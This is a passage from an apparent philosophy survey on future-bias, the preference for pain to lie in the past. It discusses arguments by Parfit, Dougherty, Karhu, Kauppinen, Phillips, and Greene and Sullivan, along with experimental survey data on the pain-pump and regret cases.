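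Parfit objected that people still care about future pain when they cannot avoid it. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable*, gives the example of someone who is certain to be tortured this afternoon. They would be far more troubled by this than by torture that was already over, although they can do nothing about either. This is a serious problem for the suggestion that people have reason to care less about past pain because they cannot control it, since that would be an equally good reason to care less about unavoidable future pain.

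Our lack of control over the past may still explain why we evolved to be future-biased. Animals that worried about future dangers could sometimes avoid them, but worrying about past ones was less useful. Parfit, Horwich, Maclaurin and Dyke, and Suhler and Callender have suggested explanations like this. Such an explanation would not show whether the bias is reasonable. People probably crave fatty food because food was once scarce, which is no reason to eat so much of it now. Evolution presumably also explains why we dislike pain, but that does not make the dislike unreasonable.

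Natural selection could have produced the bias in two ways. It might have given people a fixed tendency to care less about the past, whatever they believe about it, just as grass tastes bad to us whether or not we know it has little nutritional value. Or it might have given them a general tendency to care less about anything they believe they cannot affect. In the second case, people who thought they could affect the past would care more about it.

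Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney tested this in *Future bias in action*. Participants imagined that aliens had abducted them and given them so many painful electric shocks that they lost count. Some read that they had either received 10,000 shocks and would receive one more, or received 10,100 and would receive no more, and that they could not affect which was true. Others could choose whether to have one last shock. One of the aliens would then travel back in time and report their choice, so they would already have received 10,000 shocks if they accepted the last one and 10,100 if they refused it. In other versions the larger number was 10,001, which made the total the same either way.

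Some participants said what they would hope for or choose, and others said which option was better. The table shows the share who favored avoiding the future shock, among the 743 people (of 1,462) who answered the questions and passed the checks.

| Question | Alternatives | Cannot affect the past | Can affect the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you hope for or choose? | 1 past shock or 1 future | 76% | 60% |
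| What would you hope for or choose? | 100 past shocks or 1 future | 69% | 60% |
| Which is better? | 1 past shock or 1 future | 84% | 65% |
| Which is better? | 100 past shocks or 1 future | 66% | 40% |

Being able to affect the past made people less future-biased, as we would expect if the bias depends partly on what they think they can control. But 60 percent still said they would refuse one shock when accepting it would have spared them a hundred earlier ones. Some of them may not have fully accepted that they could change the past. The survey checked whether they knew how many shocks they would receive in total, but not whether they believed their choice would cause the earlier ones.

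Philosophers also disagree about what they would do in such cases. Kristie Miller imagines choosing between seven units of pain yesterday and five yesterday plus one tomorrow. She tentatively predicts that people would choose the smaller total. Karhu would choose the seven units to avoid tomorrow's pain. He says he would even accept seven hours of pain yesterday, instead of none, to avoid one hour of future pain.

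The researchers think their results suggest that future-bias is partly rational, because people care more about the past when they have a practical reason to. This does not answer Parfit's objection, because a general tendency to care less about whatever we cannot affect would also apply to unavoidable future pain, where it seems much harder to defend. The experiment did not test whether people have this general tendency.

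The appeal to control also makes it harder to separate future-bias from near-bias. Latham and colleagues observe that people usually have less control over the far future than over the near future. For example, it is easier to make sure that you will be hungry tomorrow morning than on a particular morning in thirty years. If having no control over the past is a good reason to ignore it, having less control over the distant future seems to be a reason to care somewhat less about it.

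They argue more generally that every explanation philosophers have proposed for one bias could also apply to the other, and would count for or against both. They also surveyed 215 people and found that future-biased people were more often near-biased (a moderate association of 0.36), which suggests that the biases share a cause. But *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* found no reliable association after excluding people who had no preference. The case against the hybrid view therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can identify a relevant difference between the biases.

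### Hopes that nobody acts on

Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, defends a restricted form of future-bias. He accepts that acting on it can lead to irrational choices, but thinks it is permissible when people do not act on it. His principle, *Only Action Fixes Utility*, has two parts:

- If someone acts on the basis of how good or bad an outcome is for her, she must continue to value it in the same way, unless she learns something new about it.
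- If she never acts on that basis, she may come to value the outcome differently as time passes, at least when pleasure or pain is at stake.

Parfit's patient has no choice about his operation, so he may hope that he had the longer one yesterday. Kauppinen contrasts him with a patient who decides on Monday to have a two-hour operation on Thursday instead of a four-hour one on Tuesday. On Wednesday she may be sorry that the operation is still ahead, but she should not wish that she had chosen Tuesday. If she then learns that the hospital has already operated on her by mistake, she may be relieved, because her choice did not affect what happened.

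Kauppinen supports the first part of the principle by arguing that people act over long periods and need to stand by their choices. The second part depends on his view that pleasures and pains are things that happen to us. When we are not trying to control them, he thinks our preferences about them need not stay the same. He also thinks an arbitrary preference need not be irrational. Someone may prefer chocolate ice cream to peppermint for no deeper reason, and in the same way, he thinks, people may simply be pleased that a pain is over.

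The comparison with ice cream is not very convincing, since enjoying a flavor more is a reason to choose it. But Kauppinen needs only the weaker claim that rationality does not forbid the preference. Podgorski's reply to Sullivan, that a preference held without a reason can still be consistent, supports this claim.

Even if Kauppinen is right, his principle does not support the hybrid view as philosophers usually understand it, because it also seems to allow near-bias that nobody acts on. For example, a patient who cannot choose the date of an operation could hope to have it next month rather than tomorrow, even if the later operation would hurt more. Kauppinen's test is whether a preference guides a choice, not whether it concerns the past or the distant future.

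### Whether concern for oneself runs in one direction

Karhu's defense would separate the two biases more clearly. He asks what gives a person a self-interested reason to care about what happens to her at other times. If the reason is that she is the same person at those times, it should apply equally to her past and her future. But many philosophers think something other than identity matters, such as psychological connections. Karhu suggests that this relation, whatever it is, may connect us more strongly to our future selves than to our past ones.

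Suppose you learn that tonight you will be vaporized in your sleep, and that by pure chance an exact duplicate of you will then appear in your bed. Many people would think this almost as bad as dying. Now suppose you learn that you are the duplicate, and that the original was vaporized last night. Karhu would find this unsettling but not nearly as bad. He concludes that self-interested concern may require our present selves to cause our future selves to be as they are, but not require any such causal link with the past.

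Someone who rejects future-bias will distrust these reactions, since they may simply be examples of it. Karhu therefore offers an independent argument, which uses a well-known thought experiment about dividing a brain. Surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two new bodies. Karhu calls the original man Wholly and the two resulting people Lefty and Righty. Both have Wholly's memories and personality. The argument has two premises:

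1. Wholly has as much self-interested reason to care about Lefty and Righty, just after the operation, as people normally have to care about their own near future.
2. If one person has full self-interested concern for another, he should give the other's self-interested reasons about as much weight as the other person should.

If this kind of concern runs equally in both directions, Lefty should have full concern for Wholly. By the second premise, he should then also share Wholly's concern for Righty, and so care about Righty's coming pain about as much as his own. But if Lefty learns that one of them is about to suffer agony, he surely has a stronger self-interested reason to hope it will be Righty. Karhu concludes that the concern does not run equally in both directions.

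A time-neutralist could reject the second premise. Lefty might care fully about everything that Wholly *experienced*, including his past pains, without sharing Wholly's interest in what would later happen to Righty. Karhu finds it hard to see how these two kinds of concern could differ much. But one plausible reason is that Wholly's pains, unlike Righty's, are part of the history that Lefty remembers as his own.

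If Karhu's argument succeeds, it supports future-bias but not near-bias, because it depends on the direction of the relation and not on distance in time. Its simplest form would give people no self-interested reason to care about past pain. Karhu also allows a weaker version, in which the relation to past selves holds to a lesser degree. The weaker version fits the experiments better.

### Arguments from uneven preferences

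Some time-neutralists argue that people are future-biased in some cases but not others, with no good reason for the difference. Brink and Dougherty claim that people are future-biased about themselves but not about others, and about pleasures and pains but not about other good and bad events. They take this as evidence that the bias is arbitrary.

To illustrate the difference between oneself and others, Parfit imagined living in exile and hearing that his dying mother would suffer terribly for several months, then hearing a day later that she had already suffered for those months and died. He did not think the later news would be a relief. However, experiments comparing people's preferences for themselves and for others gave mixed results.

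Karhu gives a further reason to be neutral between other people's past and future pain. Amy had five hours of pain yesterday, and Betty will have four hours later today. Each will have another five hours tomorrow, and one dose of a drug can spare one of them an hour of tomorrow's pain. Karhu thinks almost everyone would give the drug to Amy, because without it she will have ten hours of pain in total and Betty will have nine. If only future pain counted, Betty would have the stronger claim, because she has nine hours ahead of her and Amy has five.

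Even if we should be neutral between other people's past and future experiences, we may not have to be neutral between our own. On Karhu's view, the difference between my life and yours is relevant because I have a special relation to my own future that I do not have to any part of your life. Philosophers who rely on the passage of time would find this reply much harder to give, because time passes for everyone.

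Future bias about experiences seems to differ only in degree from future bias about other events. *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* reports that people are future-biased about events such as receiving a community service award or having someone release embarrassing photos of them, although Hare predicted that he would not care whether his wife's infidelity was past or future.

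There may also be good reasons to be less biased toward the future about some of these events. In *Old Age and the Preference for the Future*, McMahan imagines a scientist with temporary amnesia. She has either made a great discovery and will die within a month, or achieved nothing special and will live pleasantly for a few more years. Since she has always valued achievement, she might hope that she made the discovery.

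McMahan thinks the woman in the hospital could still be future-biased to some extent. At the start of her career she might have given up five years of life to make the discovery, but in the hospital she might prefer five more years to having made it. If she would still prefer the discovery to two more years, her bias has limits. Her limited bias seems reasonable, because an achievement can continue to affect how she sees her life. Parfit similarly wrote that events which cause pride or shame "gild or stain our picture of our lives".

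Time-neutralists might also object that people are more future-biased about pain than about pleasure. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* tested whether they are, and whether near-bias differs in a similar way. Participants imagined that they had taken a pill that causes three days of intense pleasure, pain, happiness or depression, and could not remember whether this had happened yet. More people were future-biased about the bad experiences than about the good ones. A second experiment, about pleasant and unpleasant tastes, smells, sights and skin sensations, found no reliable difference. When both times were in the future, people tended to want bad experiences sooner, which is the opposite of near-bias.

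The researchers find it hard to see why it should matter whether an experience is good or bad. But people may have a good reason to want a bad experience soon, as with Wheeler's operations, because that shortens the dread. Arguments of this kind also have a more general problem. If someone leaves larger tips on sunny days, the weather is a poor reason for the difference, but this doesn't show that tipping is irrational. Likewise, uneven future-bias might show only that people should be biased more consistently.

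### Whether future-bias can be rational or irrational at all

McMahan suggests that the preference for the future may be neither rational nor irrational, because it may be a basic feature of our psychology. Asking whether it is rational would then be like asking whether it is rational to have desires.

Phillips reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about imagination. She claims that a preference can be rational or irrational only if the person who has it could, in principle, think about both options and judge on that basis how much each is worth to her. When the options are pleasures or pains, the person must be able to imagine experiencing them, and to include in what she imagines every fact relevant to her preference.

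Suppose a magician offers you either a wonderful vacation in your past or a less enjoyable one in your future. If you choose the future vacation because of future-bias, it matters to you that the wonderful one is past, so you must think of it as past. But to judge how enjoyable it was, you must imagine it from the inside, which Phillips thinks means imagining it as present. You cannot coherently imagine the same experience as both past and present. She concludes that nobody can think about the options in the required way, and that the preference is therefore neither rational nor irrational.

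Phillips considers several ways around this problem. You could compare the two possible lives as whole sequences of events, but that would leave out which vacation is past. You could imagine being yourself today and remembering the wonderful vacation, but the magician is offering the vacation, not a memory of it. Or you could imagine enjoying the vacation and then imagine today, when it is over. Phillips objects that this only switches between two points of view, and that the vacation isn't both enjoyable from the inside and past in either one.

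This requirement seems too strict. Parfit's patient can imagine from the inside how much the operation hurts and also believe that it may have happened yesterday. It is unclear why he must do both in a single act of imagination before anyone can assess his preference. Phillips accepts that the best response to her argument may be to reject one of its premises.

Phillips nevertheless thinks her conclusion has an important advantage, because it would explain how near-bias can be irrational when future-bias is not. We can define near-bias in terms of what people do, such as choosing a smaller pleasure because it will come sooner. Such a choice can be irrational whether or not the person could imagine the options fully. We cannot define future-bias in this way if nobody can choose what has already happened. But the same problem of imagination probably arises for near-biased *hopes* as for future-biased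 ones, so Phillips, like Kauppinen, ends up distinguishing preferences that people act on from those they do not. Her contrast between the two biases then depends on whether future-bias affects people's choices.

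## How preferring past pain can lead to more pain

Future-bias usually has no effect on people's choices, because nothing they do now can change how much pain they have already had. But people are sometimes unsure what has already happened to them, and then their attitude to past pain can affect which risks they want to take. *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) uses this fact to construct a *pain pump*, a series of choices that each look attractive at the time but together leave a person with more pain and no benefit.

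He begins with a version of Parfit's hospital case that uses the same two operations Wheeler asked people about. On Monday a patient learns that she will have either a painful four-hour operation on Tuesday or a painful two-hour operation on Thursday, but she doesn't learn which. She will have amnesia afterwards, but a calendar by her bed will tell her the date.

On Monday she hopes for the shorter operation, but on Wednesday she hopes she has already had the longer one. So far this reversal does her no harm, because she has no choice to make on either day.

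### Paying to narrow a gamble

Dougherty's pump also requires a patient who is risk-averse. A lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying $20 or nothing has an expected value of $10, the average of the two payments. A risk-averse person would rather have a ticket with an equal chance of paying $9 or $11, which has the same expected value but a smaller gap between the outcomes.

Dougherty's patient would also give up some expected value to reduce the gap between the good and bad outcomes of any fifty-fifty gamble, however small the reduction. For example, she might exchange the original ticket, which pays $0 or $20, for one that pays $8.90 or $10.90. This reduces the gap from $20 to $2 and lowers the expected value by 10 cents. She would therefore also accept a smaller gap when the expected value stays the same.

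The pump works only if the patient is risk-averse. A patient who cared only about expected pain would judge a pill by how much pain it adds or removes on average, which does not depend on what she has already suffered. A risk-averse patient also takes into account which outcome is worse, so that she can insure herself against it, and future-bias can change which outcome she considers worse.

### Two pills and an extra minute

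In the full case, the patient is equally likely to have either of two courses of surgery:

- The *early course* is four hours of surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday.
- The *late course* is three hours of surgery on Thursday.

A doctor offers her a pill called Help Early on Monday and one called Help Late on Wednesday. Each works only if she takes it on the day she is offered it. The table shows how many minutes of pain the pills add on Thursday.

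| | Help Early | Help Late | Both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | −29 | +30 | +1 |
| Late course | +31 | −30 | +1 |

On Monday the early course is worse, with five hours of pain compared with three. If she takes Help Early, she faces either 4 hours 31 minutes of pain or 3 hours 31 minutes. The gap falls from two hours to one, and her expected pain rises by one minute. Dougherty assumes that she would accept the extra minute in exchange for the smaller gap. The exact figure doesn't matter, because there is always some increase she would accept, and the pill's effects could be adjusted to match it.

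On Wednesday she does not know whether she had four hours of surgery the day before. If she gives past pain no weight, she now prefers the early course, which leaves 31 minutes of pain to come, to the late course, which leaves 3 hours 31 minutes. Taking Help Late would change these amounts to 1 hour 1 minute and 3 hours 1 minute. That narrows the gap from three hours to two without changing her expected future pain, so she takes the pill. Whichever course she is on, she will now have one more minute of pain on Thursday than if she had refused both pills.

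Podgorski gives a simpler version, in which a patient will have either a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday. Before Monday she takes an unpleasant-tasting pill that shortens the Monday operation by ten minutes and lengthens the Wednesday one by ten. On Tuesday she takes another unpleasant-tasting pill, which shortens a Wednesday operation by ten minutes but causes ten minutes of pain on Wednesday if she has already had the Monday one. Either way, her total pain from surgery and side effects is the same as if she had taken neither pill, so she has put up with two bad tastes for no benefit.

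### Monday's self against Wednesday's

The hyperbolic discounter from the earlier money pump could protect himself by foreseeing the second trade, but foresight does not help Dougherty's patient, even if she knows about both pills from the start. The table shows how many hours and minutes of pain she has ahead of her on each day, depending on which pills she takes.

| Pills taken | Ahead on Monday (early or late course) | Gap | Ahead on Wednesday (early or late course) | Gap |
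|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5:00 or 3:00 | 2:00 | 1:00 or 3:00 | 2:00 |
| Help Early only | 4:31 or 3:31 | 1:00 | 0:31 or 3:31 | 3:00 |
| Help Late only | 5:30 or 2:30 | 3:00 | 1:30 or 2:30 | 1:00 |
| Both | 5:01 or 3:01 | 2:00 | 1:01 or 3:01 | 2:00 |

On Monday, taking Help Early narrows the gap by an hour, from two hours to one if she will refuse Help Late, and from three to two if she will take it. On Wednesday, taking Help Late also narrows the gap by an hour, whether or not she has taken Help Early. So on each day she prefers to take the pill on offer, whatever she does about the other one.

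Yet on both days she would rather take neither pill than both, because that would save her a minute of pain. From best to worst, she ranks the possibilities as follows:

- On Monday: Help Early only, neither, both, Help Late only.
- On Wednesday: Help Late only, neither, both, Help Early only.

Rankings like these form a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Here the players are the patient on Monday and the patient on Wednesday, and each betrays the other by taking a pill.

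Dougherty considers the advice that she should refuse Help Late to avoid the extra minute. By Wednesday she has already taken Help Early, so she can no longer take neither pill. She can only take Help Late as well or be left with Help Early alone, and she now ranks Help Early alone last.

These calculations assume that on Wednesday she gives no weight to Tuesday's pain. If she gave it half weight, she would count Tuesday's four hours as two, and without any pills the two courses would seem equally bad. She would then want Help Late only if she had taken Help Early. In that case foresight would help, because refusing the first pill would ensure that she also refused the second.

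With operations of these lengths, foresight is useless only to someone who gives past pain less than three-eighths of the weight they give future pain. Other lengths, with smaller pills, would make it useless to people with milder biases. But as *Bias Towards the Future* points out, the bias must do more than break ties between equal amounts of pain.

### Binding oneself and changing one's mind

Perhaps the patient's preferences are rational, and her only problem is that she cannot control what she will do later. If she could bind herself on Monday to refuse Help Late, she would do so and take Help Early alone, which she ranks first. She would then accept an extra minute of expected pain in exchange for a narrower gamble. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne similarly argue that people who do badly in puzzles with infinitely many choices may be rational but unable to bind themselves.

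Dougherty answers that this would also excuse circular preferences. He imagines Jones, who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with a pint of vanilla and pays a little to swap it for strawberry, then swaps the strawberry for chocolate and the chocolate for the original vanilla. Jones could also avoid her loss by binding herself, yet most philosophers think the loss shows that her preferences are irrational. Dougherty allows that they could be wrong.

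Jones has all her conflicting preferences at once, but the patient's preferences conflict only between Monday and Wednesday. Preferences often change predictably without any irrationality, as when a young liberal expects to be conservative by middle age. Dougherty replies that the liberal will reject her old views once she has changed her mind, whereas the patient endorses both of her rankings because, on either day, she thinks it appropriate to want her pain to be in the past. Dougherty thinks someone who endorses all her preferences in this way should act on them coherently over time.

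Podgorski doubts that we can explain what this endorsement is. It doesn't seem to be a desire to be future-biased at other times. On Monday, for example, the patient would prefer to refuse Help Late when Wednesday comes, so she has no wish to act on her bias then. The endorsement also can't simply be a belief that both rankings are rational, because then even believing that changing preferences can be rational would be irrational. Dougherty's contrast with political views seems right, but he still needs to explain why endorsing both rankings makes it irrational to have them.

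### Blaming the combination

Future-bias and risk aversion might each be rational alone but irrational together. Circular preferences are like this, since none of Jones's three preferences is wrong on its own. Hardly anyone has strong intuitions about combining future-bias with risk aversion, so we could reject the combination without giving up a strong intuition. But the lack of strong intuitions also makes this solution seem ad hoc to Dougherty. Circular preferences seem wrong even before we hear about money pumps, but he cannot see what is special about combining future-bias with risk aversion.

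In *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* (2023), Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller reply that Dougherty's own argument explains what is wrong with combining future-bias and risk aversion. Money-pump arguments show how circular preferences can leave someone worse off, and the argument about the pills is no harder to follow. If such arguments justify blaming only a combination, we can blame only the combination here. If they don't, circular preferences show that a combination can be irrational even when we have no good explanation of why. Either way, we need not conclude that future-bias or risk aversion is irrational on its own.

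This reply is persuasive. The researchers are also tempted by the stronger view that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, but their reply does not depend on it. They acknowledge that there would be more reason to blame future-bias if it also caused trouble when combined with other preferences, as Greene and Sullivan argue it does for people who want to avoid regret.

### Do people take both pills?

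Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether people combine the two attitudes. If many people were future-biased and many were risk-averse, but few were both, that would be weak evidence that people sense a problem with the combination. Because the case is complicated, they recruited 100 philosophy undergraduates and kept the 75 who answered every comprehension question correctly.

The students read a version of Dougherty's case in which a yellow pill replaced Help Early and a blue pill replaced Help Late. At the start, 92 percent preferred the late course, which has less pain in total. The researchers had predicted that most students would take each pill, and that those who took one would be more likely to take the other.

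| | Took the blue pill | Refused the blue pill |
|---|---|---|
| Took the yellow pill | 19 (25.3%) | 18 (24.0%) |
| Refused the yellow pill | 15 (20.0%) | 23 (30.7%) |

Of the students, 49.3 percent took the yellow pill, 45.3 percent took the blue pill, and about a quarter took both and so got the extra minute. There was no reliable association between the two choices. If they were independent, we would expect about 17 students to take both pills, and 19 did. So the results do not suggest that people avoid the combination.

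The researchers also used the results to ask whether future-bias or risk aversion does people more harm. Thirty-seven students took the yellow pill, 34 took the blue one, and 19 took both. Since those 19 make up a similar proportion of each group, the researchers conclude that the experiment gives no reason to blame future-bias rather than risk aversion.

However, the blue pill is a poor measure of future-bias. The researchers count the students who took it as future-biased and the rest as not. But a future-biased student who did not mind risk would have no reason to take it, because it leaves expected future pain unchanged. This may be partly why the experiment found less future-bias than most earlier studies, which found that 62 to 85 percent of people were future-biased about bad experiences. The researchers suggest that the complicated story also made the effects of each choice stand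 out less. They did not compare students who knew about both pills from the start with students who did not, so the experiment cannot show whether foresight makes a difference.

*Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* cites this experiment as evidence that future-bias can make people worse off, which might be a reason to give it up. But the students only imagined taking the pills, and real patients are very unlikely to face such a choice. The experiment suggests that some people could be exploited in this way, but it doesn't suggest that anyone's life actually goes worse because of future-bias.

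### Insurance against pain

One could also avoid Dougherty's conclusion about future-bias by saying that risk aversion is irrational. He thinks this would be surprising, because it seems reasonable to buy fire insurance from companies that expect to profit. A less drastic option is to say that people may reduce risk only when doing so doesn't worsen their expected outcome. The patient would then refuse Help Early because it adds a minute to her expected pain. If it added none, she might take both pills, but their effects would cancel out.

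Greene and Sullivan object that risk aversion about pain lacks the usual justification for risk aversion about money. An extra dollar typically matters less to people the more they already have. Suppose someone values money by its square root. A 50% chance of $20 is then worth half of √20 to her, or about 2.2, while a certain $9 is worth 3. So it makes sense for her to give up a dollar of expected value to avoid the gamble.

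Pain does not seem to work like this. If the second hour of an operation hurts as much as the first, two hours are twice as bad as one. A patient who cared about pain in proportion to how long it lasts, and had no separate dislike of risk, would refuse Help Early and be indifferent to Help Late.

Even buying fire insurance may not require risk aversion. Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues point out that a loss someone cannot recover from may also destroy their ability to earn. The true cost of a fire could be so high that insurance saves the buyer money on average, even though the insurer makes a profit.

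Podgorski thinks Greene and Sullivan's objection rests on a mistake. They assume that anyone who is risk-averse about pain must consider two hours of it more than twice as bad as one. Podgorski doubts that thinking this would clearly be irrational, and he denies that risk-averse people must think it. When economists assign utilities to outcomes, the numbers often only summarize what a person would choose. The same numbers could describe someone who thinks two hours are exactly twice as bad as one but dislikes leaving the outcome to chance. Some theories of rational choice, including Lara Buchak's, allow people to care about risk directly.

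This reply shows that risk aversion about pain could be rational. But to single out future-bias, Dougherty needs risk aversion to be more clearly rational than future-bias. The insurance example does not establish this, so he must rely on intuitions about pain itself. For example, someone might choose an hour and a minute of pain for certain over an even chance of two hours or none. That seems reasonable, but no more obviously so than wanting an operation to be over. Podgorski calls risk aversion a "rickety foundation" for an argument against future-bias because its rationality is so controversial.

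### Giving up future-bias

Dougherty sees no decisive reason to prefer any one of these solutions, but he hesitantly concludes that future-bias is irrational. He is influenced by the conflict between Monday's and Wednesday's preferences and by the lack of any good explanation of why the bias would be rational.

Dougherty hesitates because the conclusion is so hard to believe, since it would require people not to care whether their root canal surgery is about to begin or has already finished. He also cannot explain why the opposite view seems so obvious if it is wrong. The philosopher Daniel Hausman suggested to him that people might confuse a good reason to reduce their anxiety about coming pain with a reason to prefer pain to be past. Dougherty replies that the anxiety may just be a symptom of the bias.

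Following Parfit, he does see one advantage in giving up future-bias. Dying people have little to look forward to, but without this bias they could take as much comfort in the life behind them as they would in a life still to come.

In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015), Dougherty argues more firmly that future-bias is irrational. His argument relies on how people trade pleasures and pains for other goods, not on risk aversion.

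## Regret, trade-offs and evidence about the past

Dougherty's pills appeal only to people who dislike risk. But future-bias can also affect the choices of people who want to avoid regret, who make trade-offs based on what an experience is worth to them now, or who treat their own choices as evidence of what has already happened to them.

### Putting off a treat

In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan consider what a future-biased person would do to avoid regret. They use *regret* to mean only a preference for having done otherwise, which need not involve any painful feeling.

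On Monday morning, their character Jack wins a free meal at a French restaurant, which he can have on any night that week. Every night is equally convenient, and the meal would be equally good. He books it for Monday night and enjoys it. But on Tuesday morning he would rather have the meal ahead of him, so he wishes he had booked a later night. He would have the same regret if he chose any other night except the last one available, so he should book that night if he wants to avoid regret.

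Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, also considers what would happen without a deadline. Each day Jack can book the meal for the next day, and each day he declines because he knows he would regret it. If he lived forever, he might never have the meal. Someone who is also near-biased avoids this problem, because she has a reason to eat soon. But defenders of the hybrid view can't appeal to this solution, because they think near-bias is irrational.

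When there is a deadline, it is hard to see what Jack does wrong. He loses nothing by waiting, since all the nights are equally good. A future-bias that only broke ties between equally good options would make him wait, but would not make him accept a worse meal.

### Accepting a smaller treat

In Greene and Sullivan's other case, avoiding regret leads to a real loss. Billy can have two cookies now or one cookie in an hour, and he gives past pleasure no weight. If he takes the two cookies, as soon as he has eaten them he will wish he had waited, because he would still have a cookie to look forward to. If he waits, he will not regret it. Once he has eaten the later cookie, both options involve only past pleasures, which he does not care about. So if he wants to avoid regret, he will take the single cookie. He would do the same if the earlier option were ten cookies, or if the later one were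 only a morsel.

This argument requires a premise about avoiding regret. Sullivan calls hers *Weak Forecasting*, which Timmerman (2020) quotes in *Review of Time Biases*. Under this premise, someone who has, and always will have, all the relevant information about her options is permitted to prefer one she knows she will never regret to one she knows she will eventually regret. If Billy's future-bias is rational, Weak Forecasting permits him to choose one cookie over two. Sullivan thinks this choice is clearly irrational, and blames his future-bias.

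The condition about information matters because people sometimes have good reason to do what they know they will regret. Greene gives an example from Parfit, in which a flood is coming and ten miners are stuck in one of two shafts, but rescuers do not know which. If the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten miners will live. If they block the wrong one, all ten will die, and if they block neither, one will die. Blocking neither seems best, although the rescuers know they will later wish they had blocked the right shaft.

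To show that avoiding regret can be reasonable, Greene gives the example of Lucy, who now prefers steak to lobster but knows she will prefer lobster on a cruise in March. She must choose her cruise meals today, and Greene thinks she should choose lobster. That seems right, but Lucy's future preference is also a sign of what she will enjoy, whereas Billy's regret does not show that he would enjoy one cookie more than two.

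The case also depends on Billy giving past pleasure no weight. Greene argues that someone who gives it half weight has the same problem when choosing between three cookies now and two later. The table shows how much each option is worth to him at different times, with the earlier treat first.

| | When choosing | After the earlier treat | After both times have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on the past: two cookies now or one later | 2 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 0 |
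| Half weight on the past: three cookies now or two later | 3 or 2 | 1.5 or 2 | 1.5 or 1 |

Someone who gives the past half weight would regret taking three cookies, as Greene says, but only until the time for the later treat had passed. If he chose two cookies, he would later wish he had chosen three, and that regret would last. Both options lead to regret, so Weak Forecasting does not permit him to choose the smaller treat. The same is true of anyone who gives past pleasure some constant weight, however small. Most people in the astronaut experiment preferred ten favorite meals in the past to one in the future, so most people do not seem to be in Billy's position.

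Greene accepts that people can avoid the problem if they give past pleasures less weight gradually as time passes, because they will be glad of the larger treat for at least a short time. But he objects that such people would have strange preferences in Parfit's hospital. A patient might hope his operation was over if it ended six hours ago, but not if it ended four hours ago. A constant weight avoids this oddity too, because the patient's preference would not depend on how many hours had passed.

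### Whether to avoid regret

Timmerman doubts Weak Forecasting. In his example, one option brings eleven units of good and one unit of pain, and another brings five units of good and no pain. You would regret the first option only during the brief pain, and would never regret the second. Weak Forecasting then permits you to choose the second, but that choice seems clearly irrational because it leaves you much worse off.

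Sullivan could rule out this choice by appealing to her Success Principle, which requires people to prefer the greater future good. But Timmerman points out that Weak Forecasting would then add nothing to her argument. The Success Principle also requires Billy to take two cookies, and he can do this without giving up his future-bias, because both treats are in the future when he chooses and he prefers the larger one.

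Bnefsi (2023), in *Future Bias and Regret*, argues that future-biased people do not have to plan as Jack and Billy do. He accepts that people may avoid an option they would regret permanently, but not one they would regret only for a while. Jack's regret would end with the week, because after that there would be no later night he could have chosen. Bnefsi compares this to ordering an unfamiliar dish, when you may envy the other diners at first and then find that you like the new flavors. If you always avoided temporary regret, you would miss experiences like this.

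This reply seems better for Billy than for Jack. Jack's nights are equally good, so even a slight wish to avoid a few days of regret could reasonably settle which one he books. Billy gives up a cookie to avoid an hour of regret, which might be sensible if the regret were unpleasant enough. But if the regret is only a preference for having done otherwise, it is unclear what he gains. Bnefsi suggests describing such cases as people changing their minds, because "regret" implies that they chose badly. Giving up a cookie just to avoid changing your mind seems much less reasonable.

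Bnefsi also argues that regret comes in degrees. If Billy can eat the single cookie whenever he likes, he will regret that choice too, because he could always have waited longer. Bnefsi thinks that when every option is regrettable, a rational person must choose the least regrettable one. For Billy, this is the two cookies, since they are the better treat. However, this argument does not apply if the single cookie is available only at a fixed time, because Billy then has an option he will not regret.

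Greene and Sullivan accept that people, especially adults, do not usually have regrets like Jack's and Billy's. Their cases show that future-bias could influence someone determined to avoid regret, but not that it is irrational, because the harmful case requires both having no concern for past pleasure and a doubtful principle about regret.

### Paying before or after a meal

Dougherty's argument in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* doesn't depend on an aversion to risk or regret. His character Victoria cares as much about five hours of past pleasure or pain as about one hour in the future. She goes to a restaurant whose owners ask guests to pay whatever their meal is worth to them. She expects 50 minutes of pleasure, worth $1 a minute to her, so she takes out $50. After the meal, the 50 minutes are past and matter to her only as much as 10 future minutes, so she leaves $10.

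Victoria has also volunteered to clear trash from a riverbank, which she finds unpleasant. She decides beforehand that five hours would be a fair contribution. When she has finished, those five hours count for only one to her, so she concludes that she has not done enough and goes back to work. By this reasoning, she would have to work 25 hours to do her share.

Dougherty does not object to either $50 or $10 as a price for the meal. He thinks it is irrational for Victoria to be willing to pay one price beforehand and a different one afterwards. His general argument is as follows:

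1. If an amount of some good is worth exactly as much to you as a future experience, it must still be worth exactly as much to you when the experience is past.
2. If you are indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, you must be indifferent between A and C.
3. So you must be indifferent between having an experience in your past and having the same experience in your future.

For example, if a minute of future pleasure is worth $1 to Victoria, then by premise 1 a minute of past pleasure must also be worth $1 to her. By premise 2, she must then value the two minutes equally, so she cannot be future-biased.

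Most philosophers accept premise 2, so the dispute is about premise 1. Dougherty supports it by pointing out that if Victoria spends a dollar now, she will not have it later. Her past and future selves are as much her as her present self, so he thinks she needs a view of what a pleasure is worth that she can accept at all times. He also thinks this is how people normally make such decisions. If someone decides that sleeping late is worth leaving a chore undone, she should not regret it merely because the pleasure is over.

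Some evidence suggests that people want their prices to stay fixed. In Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson's experiment, people asked for more money for future work only if they had not also priced past work. Dougherty considers the price difference irrational. However, the participants may have been thinking about fair pay rather than when they would prefer to do the work.

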